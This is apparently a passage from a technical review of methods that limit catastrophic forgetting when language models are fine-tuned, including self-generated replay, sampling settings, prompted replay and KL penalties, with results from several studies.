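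Fixing the sample length adds another bias. Every sample begins at the start of a document, so short samples mostly replay the openings of documents. This did not matter much for Marek and colleagues, whose small models worked with only 256 tokens at a time, but it could be a problem for a model that people use on long reports.

### What the experiments found

In their simplest test, Marek and colleagues trained a 2-million-parameter model on four tasks in turn, all with three-digit inputs: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000 (which keeps only the last three digits of the sum). Under ordinary training, each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. The model kept its accuracy on all the earlier tasks when the team froze a copy of it before each new task, used that copy to generate examples of the earlier tasks, and mixed them into the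 training.

This is close to an ideal case for generated replay, because the problems are short and strictly formatted, and a model that has mastered addition will write almost perfect addition problems. The test also covers only four tasks, although Zhang and colleagues found replay to be one of the two most effective protections over a sequence of 100 tasks.

In a more realistic test, the team pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text for several passes, stopping when the loss on held-out mathematics began to rise. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot some of the web text. With LoRA, it learned less and forgot more. It forgot least with replay and a KL penalty, and replaying its own samples worked about as well as replaying real pretraining text.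 Replay with the ordinary next-token loss was only slightly worse. The team used a low learning rate and a high replay weight (λ = 10) to minimise forgetting, so the results show what replay can achieve under careful settings. Other experiments showed that replay protects less when a small model has almost no spare capacity, and that it permits higher learning rates.

Each sequence in these experiments began with a corpus identifier, a start token specific to its dataset, so the sampling was not wholly unconditional. Marek and colleagues explain that with a shared start token, a model trained on two datasets would have no information about which dataset the first word should come from, so its measured loss on the old dataset would rise even if it had forgotten nothing. The identifier is a sensible precaution for measuring forgetting, but it also makes sampling easier by specifying which old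 dataset to reproduce, and a downloaded chat model has no such identifier.

Given only a start token, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters, still wrote text resembling its pretraining data. The first three samples were the beginnings of a paper on a randomised controlled trial, a piece on the medieval roots of Cinderella, and a Python program. Marek and colleagues used samples like these to limit forgetting when they trained the model on Verilog.

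Instruction tuning probably leaves this ability in place because developers usually compute the loss only on the assistant's answers, a practice known as loss masking. The model then gets no direct training on what should follow a lone start token, so its old predictions there can survive. Other chat models may behave differently, especially if their developers trained on whole conversations, so it is worth reading a few dozen samples before relying on them. Even good samples will be mostly articles, stories and code. They are a natural choice for protecting general knowledge, but they contain few examples of an assistant answering or refusing a request.

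### Special tokens and empty user turns

The idea of having a language model generate its own replay data predates chat models. In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) trained the smallest GPT-2 model on a series of tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, classifying film reviews and turning English into database queries. They wrote every example as a passage, a question and an answer. The model learned both to give the answer and to generate the whole example when given a special token. Before each new task, they used that token to generate examples of the earlier tasks and added them to the training data. They discarded samples that did not contain exactly one answer marker, which made up at most 1% of the total.

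Averaged over all six orders of three tasks, ordinary fine-tuning ended with a score of 39.3%. Adding generated examples equal to 20% of each new dataset raised the score to 79.7%, close to the 81.5% from training on all three tasks together. On a series of five tasks, stored examples equal to 5% of the new data did slightly better than generated ones equal to 20% (74.5% against 74.3%). When the order of the tasks was reversed, the generated examples did better (76.9% against 75.9%). Real examples are probably more useful than generated ones, but these experiments do not establish by how much.

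With a single generation token for all tasks, examples of the oldest tasks became scarce, because each round sampled from a model that had been trained on few of them. If replay equals 1% of the new data, the first task makes up about 1% of the training for the second task and about 0.01% of the training for the third. Sun and colleagues therefore gave each task its own token and generated equal numbers of examples for each. Even then, the model sometimes generated an example for the wrong task, such as a film review instead of a database query. One sample that the team listed as normal contained a factual error, that the Gaddafi family moved to Egypt in 1856.

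Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, found that a chat model can produce example conversations without special training. They gave Llama 3 chat models only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message, and the models wrote a plausible request. The researchers then put each request into a complete template and had the same model answer it. Two models produced 4 million conversations this way, over half of them requests for information.

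The method works even on models whose developers masked the loss on user messages. Marek and colleagues chose the lone start token partly because they thought a model trained this way might not be able to write user requests. The Magpie results suggest that this worry is exaggerated, at least for the models Xu and colleagues tried. However, sampling from a start token produces documents, while sampling from an empty user turn produces conversations.

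Xu and colleagues built their dataset to train other models and did not test it as replay. Fewer than 1% of the conversations contained potentially harmful requests or answers, so replaying the dataset would give a model little practice in refusing. The team also generated every answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the answers are usually sensible but lack the variety of the model's ordinary behaviour.

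### How sampling settings change what is replayed

Most software for running language models alters the probabilities before drawing a token. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 favours likely tokens even more, and one above 1 gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability is at least p, so it keeps few tokens when the model is confident and many when it is not. Here is how each setting changes an invented choice between four tokens:

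| Setting | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities (T = 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| T = 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |

Only the first row reproduces the reference model's probabilities. With a hard-target loss, the other rows train the model towards the altered probabilities. Replay made with k = 2, for example, would change the behaviour it was supposed to protect by training the model never to use the third and fourth tokens.

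Top-p sampling with p = 0.99 removes at most 1% of the probability at each step, but the effect adds up over a long text. If it removed the full 1% every time, about 92% of 256-token samples drawn from the full distribution would contain at least one excluded token. The excluded tokens include mistakes, but also unusual names, technical terms and words from other languages. When there is no prompt, the first few tokens matter most because they determine whether the model writes a news story, a program or a page of Spanish. Limiting the choice to 20 tokens at that point, as Sun and colleagues did with top-k sampling, could remove whole kinds of document.

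There are good reasons to accept some distortion. A weak model sampled at temperature 1 can produce nonsense after one unlucky token, and training on nonsense wastes effort. Higher temperatures can also be useful for a dataset meant to cover many subjects. When Xu and colleagues varied the temperature from 1 to 1.2 and top-p from 0.99 to 1, the higher settings produced requests that were slightly worse but also harder and much more varied. For replay, it is safer to start at temperature 1 with top-k and top-p switched off. Many programs switch those two on by default, so the developer should set all three explicitly. If too many samples are unusable, it is better to discard the broken ones afterwards, as long as the filter does not also remove rare languages or unusual formats.

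## Sampling replay data from prompts, and how it differs from unprompted sampling

A chat model given only a start token rarely writes text in which an assistant answers someone. Prompted sampling produces such examples by giving the reference model a set of requests and saving its answers for replay. The developer can then choose which behaviour to rehearse, but has to think of that behaviour in advance.

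### Collecting requests and answers

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) give a simple example of the whole procedure in *InstructReplay*. They took 9,600 requests from a public instruction dataset, in equal numbers for instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. They dropped duplicates and very long requests, and checked that the rest did not overlap in wording with their test questions. Each chat model answered every request once in its own chat template, at temperature 1 with top-k and top-p switched off. Every training batch then held equal numbers of new examples and saved answers.

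A developer can also build the prompts by hand. *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026), a study of language models that find documents by generating their identifiers, describes a pool of 4,096 prompts made up of ordinary text for the model to continue, questions from the search dataset MS MARCO, and templates for arithmetic and logic problems filled with varying numbers and names. If the product is already in use, its users' past requests are probably the best match, provided the developer has permission to use them.

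Replay preserves general ability better when the model writes the answers itself than when they come from a public dataset. Shi and colleagues compared the two using the same requests and the same hard-target loss. Average scores on five general tests fell by 7.5 points with the dataset's answers and by 3.1 with the model's own. One of the three models, SmolLM3, lost 12 to 18 points on the knowledge test MMLU when it replayed the dataset's answers. Many of those answers began with an empty reasoning block, which the model learned to copy, but removing the block did not restore the score.

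Filtering the answers changes what the model learns from replay. If a model solves 70% of a set of problems and the developer keeps only the correct solutions, a hard-target loss pushes it towards solving all of them. The developer may welcome this, but it changes the model's behaviour rather than preserving it. A filter that favours helpful answers could also remove refusals that the developer wanted to keep. Shi and colleagues did not filter for correctness, but they cut answers off at 512 tokens. More than a third of the answers reached that limit, so replay did not directly preserve the model's behaviour in the later parts of long answers.

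Replay usually uses loss masking too, so only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss. Training on requests from a dataset would pull the model towards imitating the people or programs that wrote them. Long system prompts that recur across many examples would also make up much of the loss, and a small LoRA adapter might use its capacity to memorise them. In a conversation with several turns, the loss can cover every assistant turn or only the last one.

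### Inventing requests from a few examples

Self-Synthesized Rehearsal is an early version of prompted sampling for language models that learn several tasks in turn. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, assumed that a developer still has a few examples of each earlier task but not the full data. Before each new task, the method works as follows:

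1. Show the base model two examples of an earlier task and let it write another, with both a request and an answer.
2. Replace the answer with one from the latest model, which has learned all the tasks so far.
3. Sort the results into 20 clusters by similarity and keep those nearest the cluster centres, up to 10% of the size of the original dataset.

The base model generates the examples because fine-tuning on specific tasks tends to weaken a model's ability to imitate examples in its prompt. The latest model generates the answers because its skills are the ones that further fine-tuning could erode.

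Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on five tasks, including summarisation, translation and sentiment analysis, with 2,000 examples of each. They scored answers by word overlap with the expected ones and averaged the scores over three task orders. Without replay, the final score was 19.0. Replaying a random 10% of the real data raised it to 50.3, and the synthetic examples raised it to 52.2, close to the 53.1 from training on all five tasks together.

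The rewriting step accounted for much of the benefit, and scores fell without it. Real requests also gave better results when paired with the latest model's answers than with their original ones. Clustering mattered less, since random selection sometimes did better.

The method protected general abilities less completely. Training the chat model Alpaca 7B on the same five tasks lowered its MMLU score from 41.0% to 34.1% without replay and to 37.1% with it. The method also needs at least a few examples of whatever the developer wants to protect, but someone who downloads a chat model often has no list of what it learned.

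### Letting the model write the first user turn

*Talking to Yourself* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for examples with a method called SA-SFT (self-augmented supervised fine-tuning). Before training, the model writes a user request and then answers it in a separate call, so each "dialogue" is a single exchange. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models generate the request from an empty user turn, as in Magpie. This did not work reliably with Llama 2, so the team asked those models for "some questions about everyday life" instead, which probably gives a narrower range of subjects.

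The new data was 10,000 examples from five tasks, and the team added the same number of exchanges written by the model itself. They tested five chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B when they trained all its weights. UltraChat is a public dataset of conversations, and the AGIEval questions come from Chinese university entrance exams.

| Test | Before | New tasks only | With UltraChat | With its own dialogues |
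|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 12.2 | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.8 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.8 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 65.6 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 61.1 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 63.2 |
| Chinese exams (AGIEval) | 39.0 | 19.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 |

The model's own dialogues fully restored instruction following, but recovered only about two thirds of the loss in mathematics and half of that on the Chinese exams. In all 50 comparisons across models and tests, SA-SFT did at least as well as training on the new tasks alone, but it sometimes fell well short of the original model. Llama 2 7B scored 44.6% on instruction following before fine-tuning, 0.7% after training on the new tasks alone, and 25.1% with its own dialogues added.

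Two further experiments, both with LoRA on Llama 3 8B, tested the amount of replay and its source. More replay generally helped mathematics, but scores on the new tasks dropped sharply above 1.25 generated exchanges per new example. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend one generated exchange per new example. When they replaced the model's own dialogues with dialogues generated by Qwen2.5 7B, the GSM8K score fell from 74.2% to 62.4%. This was lower than the 65.6% from training without replay, even though Qwen2.5 7B is better at mathematics than Llama 3 8B.

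Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, also start from an empty user turn. They reason that the requests a model generates there should resemble those in its original instruction tuning, so they collected 100,000 from Llama 3 70B Instruct to reconstruct that distribution. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 72B each wrote three answers to every request and scored all nine, and the answer with the highest average score went into the replay set. The final mixture was 83% replay data and 17% medical questions and answers.

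The original model averaged 39.00 over four general tests, and the model trained on this mixture averaged 39.21. Replacing the reconstructed dataset with each of eight public datasets gave averages from 35.91 to 38.81. A simpler version, which used one unfiltered answer per request from Llama itself, averaged 38.81. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require the committee, and the few tenths of a point it added could be chance. The simpler version differed more clearly from the public datasets on hard mathematics problems, where it scored 23.1%, close to the original model's 23.3%, while the public datasets gave 15.4% to 22.3%.

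We can learn little from these results about the balance between learning and forgetting, because the comparison includes only general tests and no medical scores. Such a large share of replay, at a low learning rate, would limit forgetting in any case. Training on GPT-4's answers may also improve a model, but it replaces the model's own tone and refusals with GPT-4's.

The four methods differ mainly in where the first user turn comes from and who answers it.

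| Method | First user turn | Answers | Selection of answers | Amount of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Base model, after two examples | Latest model | Nearest to cluster centres | 10% of each earlier dataset |
| Sun and colleagues | Empty user turn, or a request for everyday questions | Reference model | None | Same number as new examples |
| Ding and Wang | Empty user turn | Reference model and two others | Highest average score | 83% of the mixture |
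| Shi and colleagues | Public dataset | Reference model | None | Same number as new examples |

### What each kind of sampling covers

Suppose a text consists of a prompt x and an answer y. Write p₀ for the reference model's probabilities and p_θ for the trained model's. The probability of the whole text is p(x) p(y | x), and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the KL divergence over whole texts splits in two:

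$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(x,y)\,\|\,p_\theta(x,y)\big)=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)}_{\text{prompts}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\Big]}_{\text{answers}}$$

The prompt term measures changes in the prompts the model would write by itself. The answer term measures changes in its answers, averaged over prompts weighted by how often the reference model writes them.

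Unprompted sampling covers both terms of the divergence. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) show in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* that the ordinary next-token loss on complete unprompted samples is an unbiased estimate of the whole divergence, up to a constant. This assumes that text generated from a start token is a fair sample of everything the model might write.

Prompted sampling with the loss on answers only drops the prompt term and replaces the model's own distribution of prompts with the developer's choice, r:

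$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Dropping the prompt term does a chat model little harm, since its users write the prompts. It matters more for a base model, or if a developer later wants the fine-tuned model to generate its own requests for another round of replay. SA-SFT falls between the two kinds of sampling because, for most of its models, the prompts follow the model's own distribution of user requests, but the loss covers only the answers.

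The choice of prompt distribution r determines how strongly training protects each behaviour, and a prompt with zero weight gets no direct protection. It does not change what the model should answer, because for any r the penalty is zero when the trained model gives the same distribution of answers as the reference model.

Prompting can produce far more refusals than unprompted sampling does from the same number of samples. Suppose one unprompted sample in 1,000 contains a refusal. A collection of 10,000 would then contain about ten, though chance could easily make it five or fifteen. If the model refuses 90% of harmful requests, prompting it with 500 of them would yield about 450 refusals, the number expected from 450,000 unprompted samples. Adding these 500 answers to the 10,000 samples would raise the share of refusals in the replay data from 0.1% to about 4.4%. The increase matters because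 at 0.1%, a model could stop refusing altogether and the average replay loss would hardly change.

Even those ten refusals might be the wrong kind, since a story character turning down a request differs from an assistant declining one inside the chat template. The content of start-token samples also varies between models. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) trained models on their own start-token text and found brief gains in reasoning, mathematics and code for a small Qwen model. The effect depended on the model, and the paper's explanation is that such text concentrates on what is already most probable under the model.

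### Comparisons on the same model

Shi and colleagues compared the two kinds of sampling. They taught three chat models of 3 billion to 4 billion parameters new facts from technical documents or recent biomedical articles. In each case they applied the same KL penalty, but to different replay text. The start-token samples matched the prompted answers in number and length. The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and subject. All columns except the last are in percentage points.

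| Text under the KL penalty | Gain on new facts | Average drop on five tests | Drop in instruction following | Drop in code | Answer length, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 28.1 | 44.9 | 30.5 | 11% |
| The new training answers | 14.0 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 21.4 | 19% |
| Start-token samples | 15.6 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 62% |
| Own answers to general requests | 15.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 85% |

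Much of the damage came from the models learning to answer briefly. The new training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' ordinary answers to general requests averaged about 340. After fine-tuning without replay, one model wrote a single sentence when asked for a letter. Start-token samples contain no answers in the chat template, so they limit this change only indirectly.

Prompted replay led to less forgetting in all six combinations. Its advantage in gain minus drop ranged from 1.3 to 11.1 points, and in four of the six it was too large to be explained by the choice of test questions.

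The experiment favours prompted sampling in some ways. Shi and colleagues tuned the penalty weight for prompted replay, then used the same weight, 0.25, for the start-token samples. Marek and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for chat models, and their start-token samples with a KL penalty nearly eliminated forgetting in their Verilog experiment. Shi and colleagues also used five tests, four of which closely resemble the categories of their replay requests. A test of general text prediction might have given a different result.

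Bansal and Sanghavi used different prompts and found the opposite ranking. They trained a small base model on mathematics exercises and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical questions. Replaying unprompted samples preserved the models' earlier abilities better than replaying their answers to the questions in the new training data. They attribute this to a conflict between the two losses, because the second method trains the model on both its old answer and the new answer to the same question.

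The two studies are compatible. Shi and colleagues also found little benefit in penalising changes on the new task's own examples, although that penalty covered only about a tenth as many tokens as the other penalties. This finding is a reason to take replay prompts from outside the new task. The reasoning model in the other study also differs from an ordinary chat model because its habits appear without a prompt. Its start-token samples often contained "Wait", a word such models use when they reconsider a step.

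### Behaviour outside the chosen prompts

A developer who replays only a few behaviours may lose the rest. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify the stance of Chinese texts, then tested it on four tasks that no replay had covered. Accuracy on these tasks fell by an average of 4.34 points without replay and 3.99 points with replay of a single earlier task, so replaying one task barely protected the others. When the model generated replay for four tasks (general knowledge, mathematics, everyday situations and reading comprehension), average accuracy on the tests rose by 1.07 points. The gain on the new task was about 28 points in all three cases.

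The four test tasks were science questions, arithmetic word problems and two kinds of common-sense question, all fairly similar to what the model had rehearsed. The result shows that protection extends to similar tasks, but not that it would extend to refusals or another language.

Replay also gives some protection to skills that the replayed text doesn't cover. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o label the generated dialogues and removed those about mathematics, logic or code, which made up 5% of the Llama 3 8B dialogues and 11% of the Qwen dialogues. The Llama model still scored 73.7% on mathematics, compared with 74.2% with the full set and 65.6% without replay. They conclude that much of the loss comes from a change in the style of the answers, which any text in the model's own style can counteract. The shrinking answers in the study by Shi and colleagues fit this explanation.

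Style does not explain every loss. In Drayson's trials, replaying generated chat answers did not restore the lost mathematical ability. If general replay does not restore a skill, the replay data probably needs to include prompts for that skill.

The model can sometimes help choose which earlier tasks to rehearse. Cho and colleagues told each model about the new task and let it pick two of the four earlier tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model then kept 95.7% of its correct answers on the unrehearsed tasks, compared with 92.9% when the two tasks were picked at random and 96.0% when it rehearsed all four. Models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters chose no better than chance.

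Extra replay coverage takes less away from learning the new task when replay is added to the new data than when it replaces some of it. In a small test with 256 training examples, Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of them with replay. The worst drop on an unrehearsed task shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68, but the gain on the new task also fell, from 1.17 points to 0.49.

Gaps in a prompt set are easy to miss because they often concern the form of a conversation rather than its subject. Only 25 of the 9,600 requests that Shi and colleagues used included earlier assistant turns, and they switched reasoning mode off while collecting the answers. Their replay data therefore gave little direct protection to behaviour in long conversations or reasoning mode. They also did not test safety. A developer can find such gaps by comparing the prompts with the test suite, then add requests for any behaviour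 that the suite measures but the prompts miss. Some start-token samples are also worth including because they may cover behaviour that nobody thought to list. Shi and colleagues tested the two kinds of replay only separately, so their results do not show how much a mixture would add.

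## Choosing the loss and its weight on replay data

The usual training objective is the sum introduced earlier, L_new + λL_replay, where λ is the weight of the replay loss. The new-task loss is normally the hard-target loss, and the replay loss can be either a hard-target loss or a KL penalty. For one position in a replay text, let p₀(v) be the reference model's probability that token v comes next, p(v) the trained model's, and y the token that actually follows. At this position, the hard-target loss L_hard is −log p(y), and the KL penalty L_KL is the forward KL divergence between p₀ and p. The hard-target loss requires only the text, but the KL penalty also requires the reference model's probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the training program has to run both models.

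### Why the two losses agree on the model's own text

A language model first computes a score z for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The gradients of the two losses with respect to the score of token v are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{hard}}}{\partial z_v}=p(v)-\mathbf 1[v=y],\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{KL}}}{\partial z_v}=p(v)-p_0(v)$$

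The term 1[v = y] is one for the token in the text and zero for every other token. If the replay text is sampled from the reference model at temperature 1, then y equals v with probability p₀(v). The average of 1[v = y] is therefore p₀(v), so the two losses have the same expected gradient. This also holds for whole texts because the earlier tokens come from the reference model too. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) proves more generally that replacing the full target probabilities with a random estimate preserves the expected gradient as long as the estimate's average equals them.

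Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and current probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The KL divergence is about 0.085 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The gradients are as follows.

| Loss | Chance of this target | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard target, token 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard target, token 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
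| Hard target, token 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| **Weighted average of hard targets** | | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **KL penalty** | | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Training moves each score against its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the token's score. The gradients in each row sum to zero, which is a useful check on new code. *Distillation with Errors* (2026) proves that this holds for any differentiable loss on softmax probabilities.

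The KL penalty always raises the score of token 1, which has become too unlikely, while the hard-target loss lowers it three times in ten. Even when the trained model matches the reference model exactly and the KL gradient is zero, each hard target still changes the scores. In this example, the squared size of this noise averages 0.46, compared with 0.06 for the correction. If every position needed the same correction, averaging over about eight sampled tokens would reduce the noise to the size of the correction. Once training had closed half the gap, it would take about 31 tokens.

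Real batches contain thousands of tokens, so much of this noise averages out. This is consistent with the earlier result that replaying a small model's own samples with hard targets did only slightly worse than a KL penalty. Marek and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to noisier gradients and small replay batches. Noise matters more at a high λ, because λ multiplies the noise along with the correction.

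The equivalence holds for forward KL, which weights tokens by the reference model's probabilities. Reverse KL has a different gradient, p(v)[log(p(v)/p₀(v)) − D], where D is the reverse KL divergence. The factor p(v) makes this gradient tiny for a token that the trained model has almost stopped using. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.001 and the others have grown in proportion, both losses raise its score, but the gradient's magnitude is about 0.2 with forward KL and less than 0.006 with reverse KL. Forward KL is therefore the better default for restoring behaviour that has nearly disappeared.

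### Text from another source

Now suppose the replay text comes from a public dataset in which the three tokens follow this context with frequencies of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The average hard-target gradient becomes (0.3, 0.1, −0.4), so training lowers the probability of token 1 even further and raises that of token 3. The hard-target loss would also push an undamaged copy of the reference model away from its own predictions. The KL gradient is still (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), because its formula does not include the token that follows in the text. The source of the text determines only the contexts in which the KL penalty compares the two models.

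For the same reason, top-k sampling or filtering for correct answers changes which passages a KL penalty applies to, but not the predictions it trains the model to match.

Marek and colleagues tested the difference on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the chat model they trained to write Verilog from English descriptions. They used about 200,000 examples from a cleaned Verilog dataset and stopped training when the loss on held-out examples began to rise. For replay they tried samples the model generated from its start token and, because Llama's pretraining data is unreleased, text from OLMo 3's pretraining data. They measured learning by next-token accuracy on held-out Verilog, and forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge (MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge).

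A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. The hard-target loss on OLMo text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no replay at all. The team thinks this is probably because the loss forced the model to learn a second new distribution on top of Verilog.

This was the study's only experiment with a billion-parameter model, and it covered one new task. Next-token accuracy does not show whether the circuits work, and the three knowledge tests do not measure refusals, tone or instruction following. The result is still credible because it is what we would expect from the gradients.

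However, hard-target replay of substitute text is not always harmful. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, it cut forgetting to about a third. The models forgot a great deal without replay, so even a rough substitute could move them back toward their earlier behaviour. When fine-tuning does less damage, the shift toward the substitute text may outweigh the benefit of replay. A KL penalty avoids having to guess which case applies.

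### Choosing the inputs for the penalty

A KL penalty compares the fine-tuned model with the original only on the text the developer supplies. That text can be general replay data, examples from the new task, or a small set meant to protect one behaviour.

The new task's examples are the most convenient choice, since they are already in the batch. *RL's Razor* also offers some reason to use them, as it found that drift measured on the new task predicts forgetting elsewhere. The drawback is that the two losses then compete at the same positions. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, show that adding the penalty amounts to training on a blended target:

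$$r(v)=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,p_0(v)+\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\mathbf 1[v=y]$$

If the reference probabilities are again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the new task teaches token 3, the blended target gives token 3 a probability of 0.92 with λ = 0.1, 0.55 with λ = 1 and 0.18 with λ = 10. At λ = 10, a model that fitted the target perfectly would still give its old answer the highest probability. This limit does not apply to general replay text, because the new task teaches nothing at those positions. This is one reason a weight of 10 can work on replay text but would be far too high on the task's own examples.

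#### The hallucination study

The most detailed evidence in favour of using task inputs concerns factual knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied one kind of hallucination, in which a model wrongly answers a question it could answer before fine-tuning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 16,000 short questions about places and artworks. It already knew half of the answers. They then tested it on facts of the same kinds that it had known before fine-tuning but that were not in the training data.

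Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the team trained only on facts the model already knew, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself.

Their remedy, which they call self-distillation, works as follows:

1. Train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format.
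2. Freeze a copy of this model as the reference.
3. Continue training on known and new facts, with a KL penalty towards the frozen copy on the same questions and answers.

They set λ to 1 and used a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens both models' probabilities before the comparison. Held-out accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary SFT. Unlike on-policy self-distillation, this method never requires the model to generate text.

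Two models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The penalty helped even more with facts that the original model knew only unreliably. In the small model, accuracy on these facts fell from about 64% to 43% with ordinary SFT but only to about 58% with the penalty.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, without retuning the settings. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary SFT and 1.7 points below with the penalty. A judge model preferred the penalised model's answers to the dataset's reference answers 52.3% of the time, and the ordinary SFT model's answers 50.5% of the time. With only 200 questions, that difference could be noise, but there is no sign that the penalty made the answers worse.

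Further tests help explain why a penalty on the new questions can protect old facts. The team invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names but by at most 4 with the identifiers. The old facts most at risk are therefore those that the model represents much like the new ones, and the new questions are similar enough to those old facts for the penalty to help. This gives no reason to expect the penalty to protect a chat model's essays or refusals.

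When the team used the untouched model as the reference, instead of the copy trained on known facts, the model learned more slowly and kept fewer of the held-out facts. The untouched model had not learned the question format, so the penalty also discouraged learning that format.

#### Mixed results on other tasks

A similar penalty was less successful in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, where Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to answer questions about news events after its training cutoff. A weight of 0.1 gave about the same accuracy on these questions as ordinary SFT, but accuracy was substantially lower at weights of 0.3 and above. They used the original model as the reference, which may explain part of the difference from Kaplan and colleagues' results. Training time may explain more of it, since Kaplan and colleagues trained for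 50 passes and found that stronger penalties mainly delayed learning.

Li and colleagues tried the penalty on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they trained to repair software using 1,000 recorded AI agent sessions. The table shows how many problems each version solved. A penalty weight of 1.9 corresponds to a blended target with 35% of its weight on the recorded token.

| Training | Software repair (of 89) | Science (of 198) | Tool use (of 200) | Code (of 120) | KL from the reference model |
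|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 | 0 |
| SFT | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 | 0.073 |
| SFT with λ = 0.1 | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 | 0.043 |
| SFT with λ ≈ 1.9 | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 | 0.006 |
| Blend set for each turn | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 | 0.008 |

The light penalty nearly halved the drift but did not stop scores on the other tests from falling. The heavy penalty preserved more but eliminated the whole gain in software repair. The last row shows the team's own method, which varies the blend from one turn to the next. It gives the reference model a hint about the agent's next action and trains harder on turns that the hint makes much more predictable. Each version was run only once, so differences of a few problems mean little. However, the table does show that less drift on the new task does not necessarily mean less forgetting elsewhere.

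*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* found a much larger benefit. It used LoRA to train Qwen chat models of four sizes, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text and composing headlines, with only 1,000 examples each. It applied a reverse KL penalty on the new task's examples and replayed web text with a hard-target loss, using one replay example for each new one. The results below are averages in points, and a negative drop means scores on the general tests improved.

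| Penalty weight | Drop, no replay | Gain, no replay | Drop, with replay | Gain, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

A penalty weight of 0.001 reduced forgetting without hurting performance on the new task. A weight of 0.01 almost eliminated forgetting but reduced the gain on the new task by over a quarter, and a weight of 0.1 eliminated most of that gain. Adding replay made a lighter penalty more effective.

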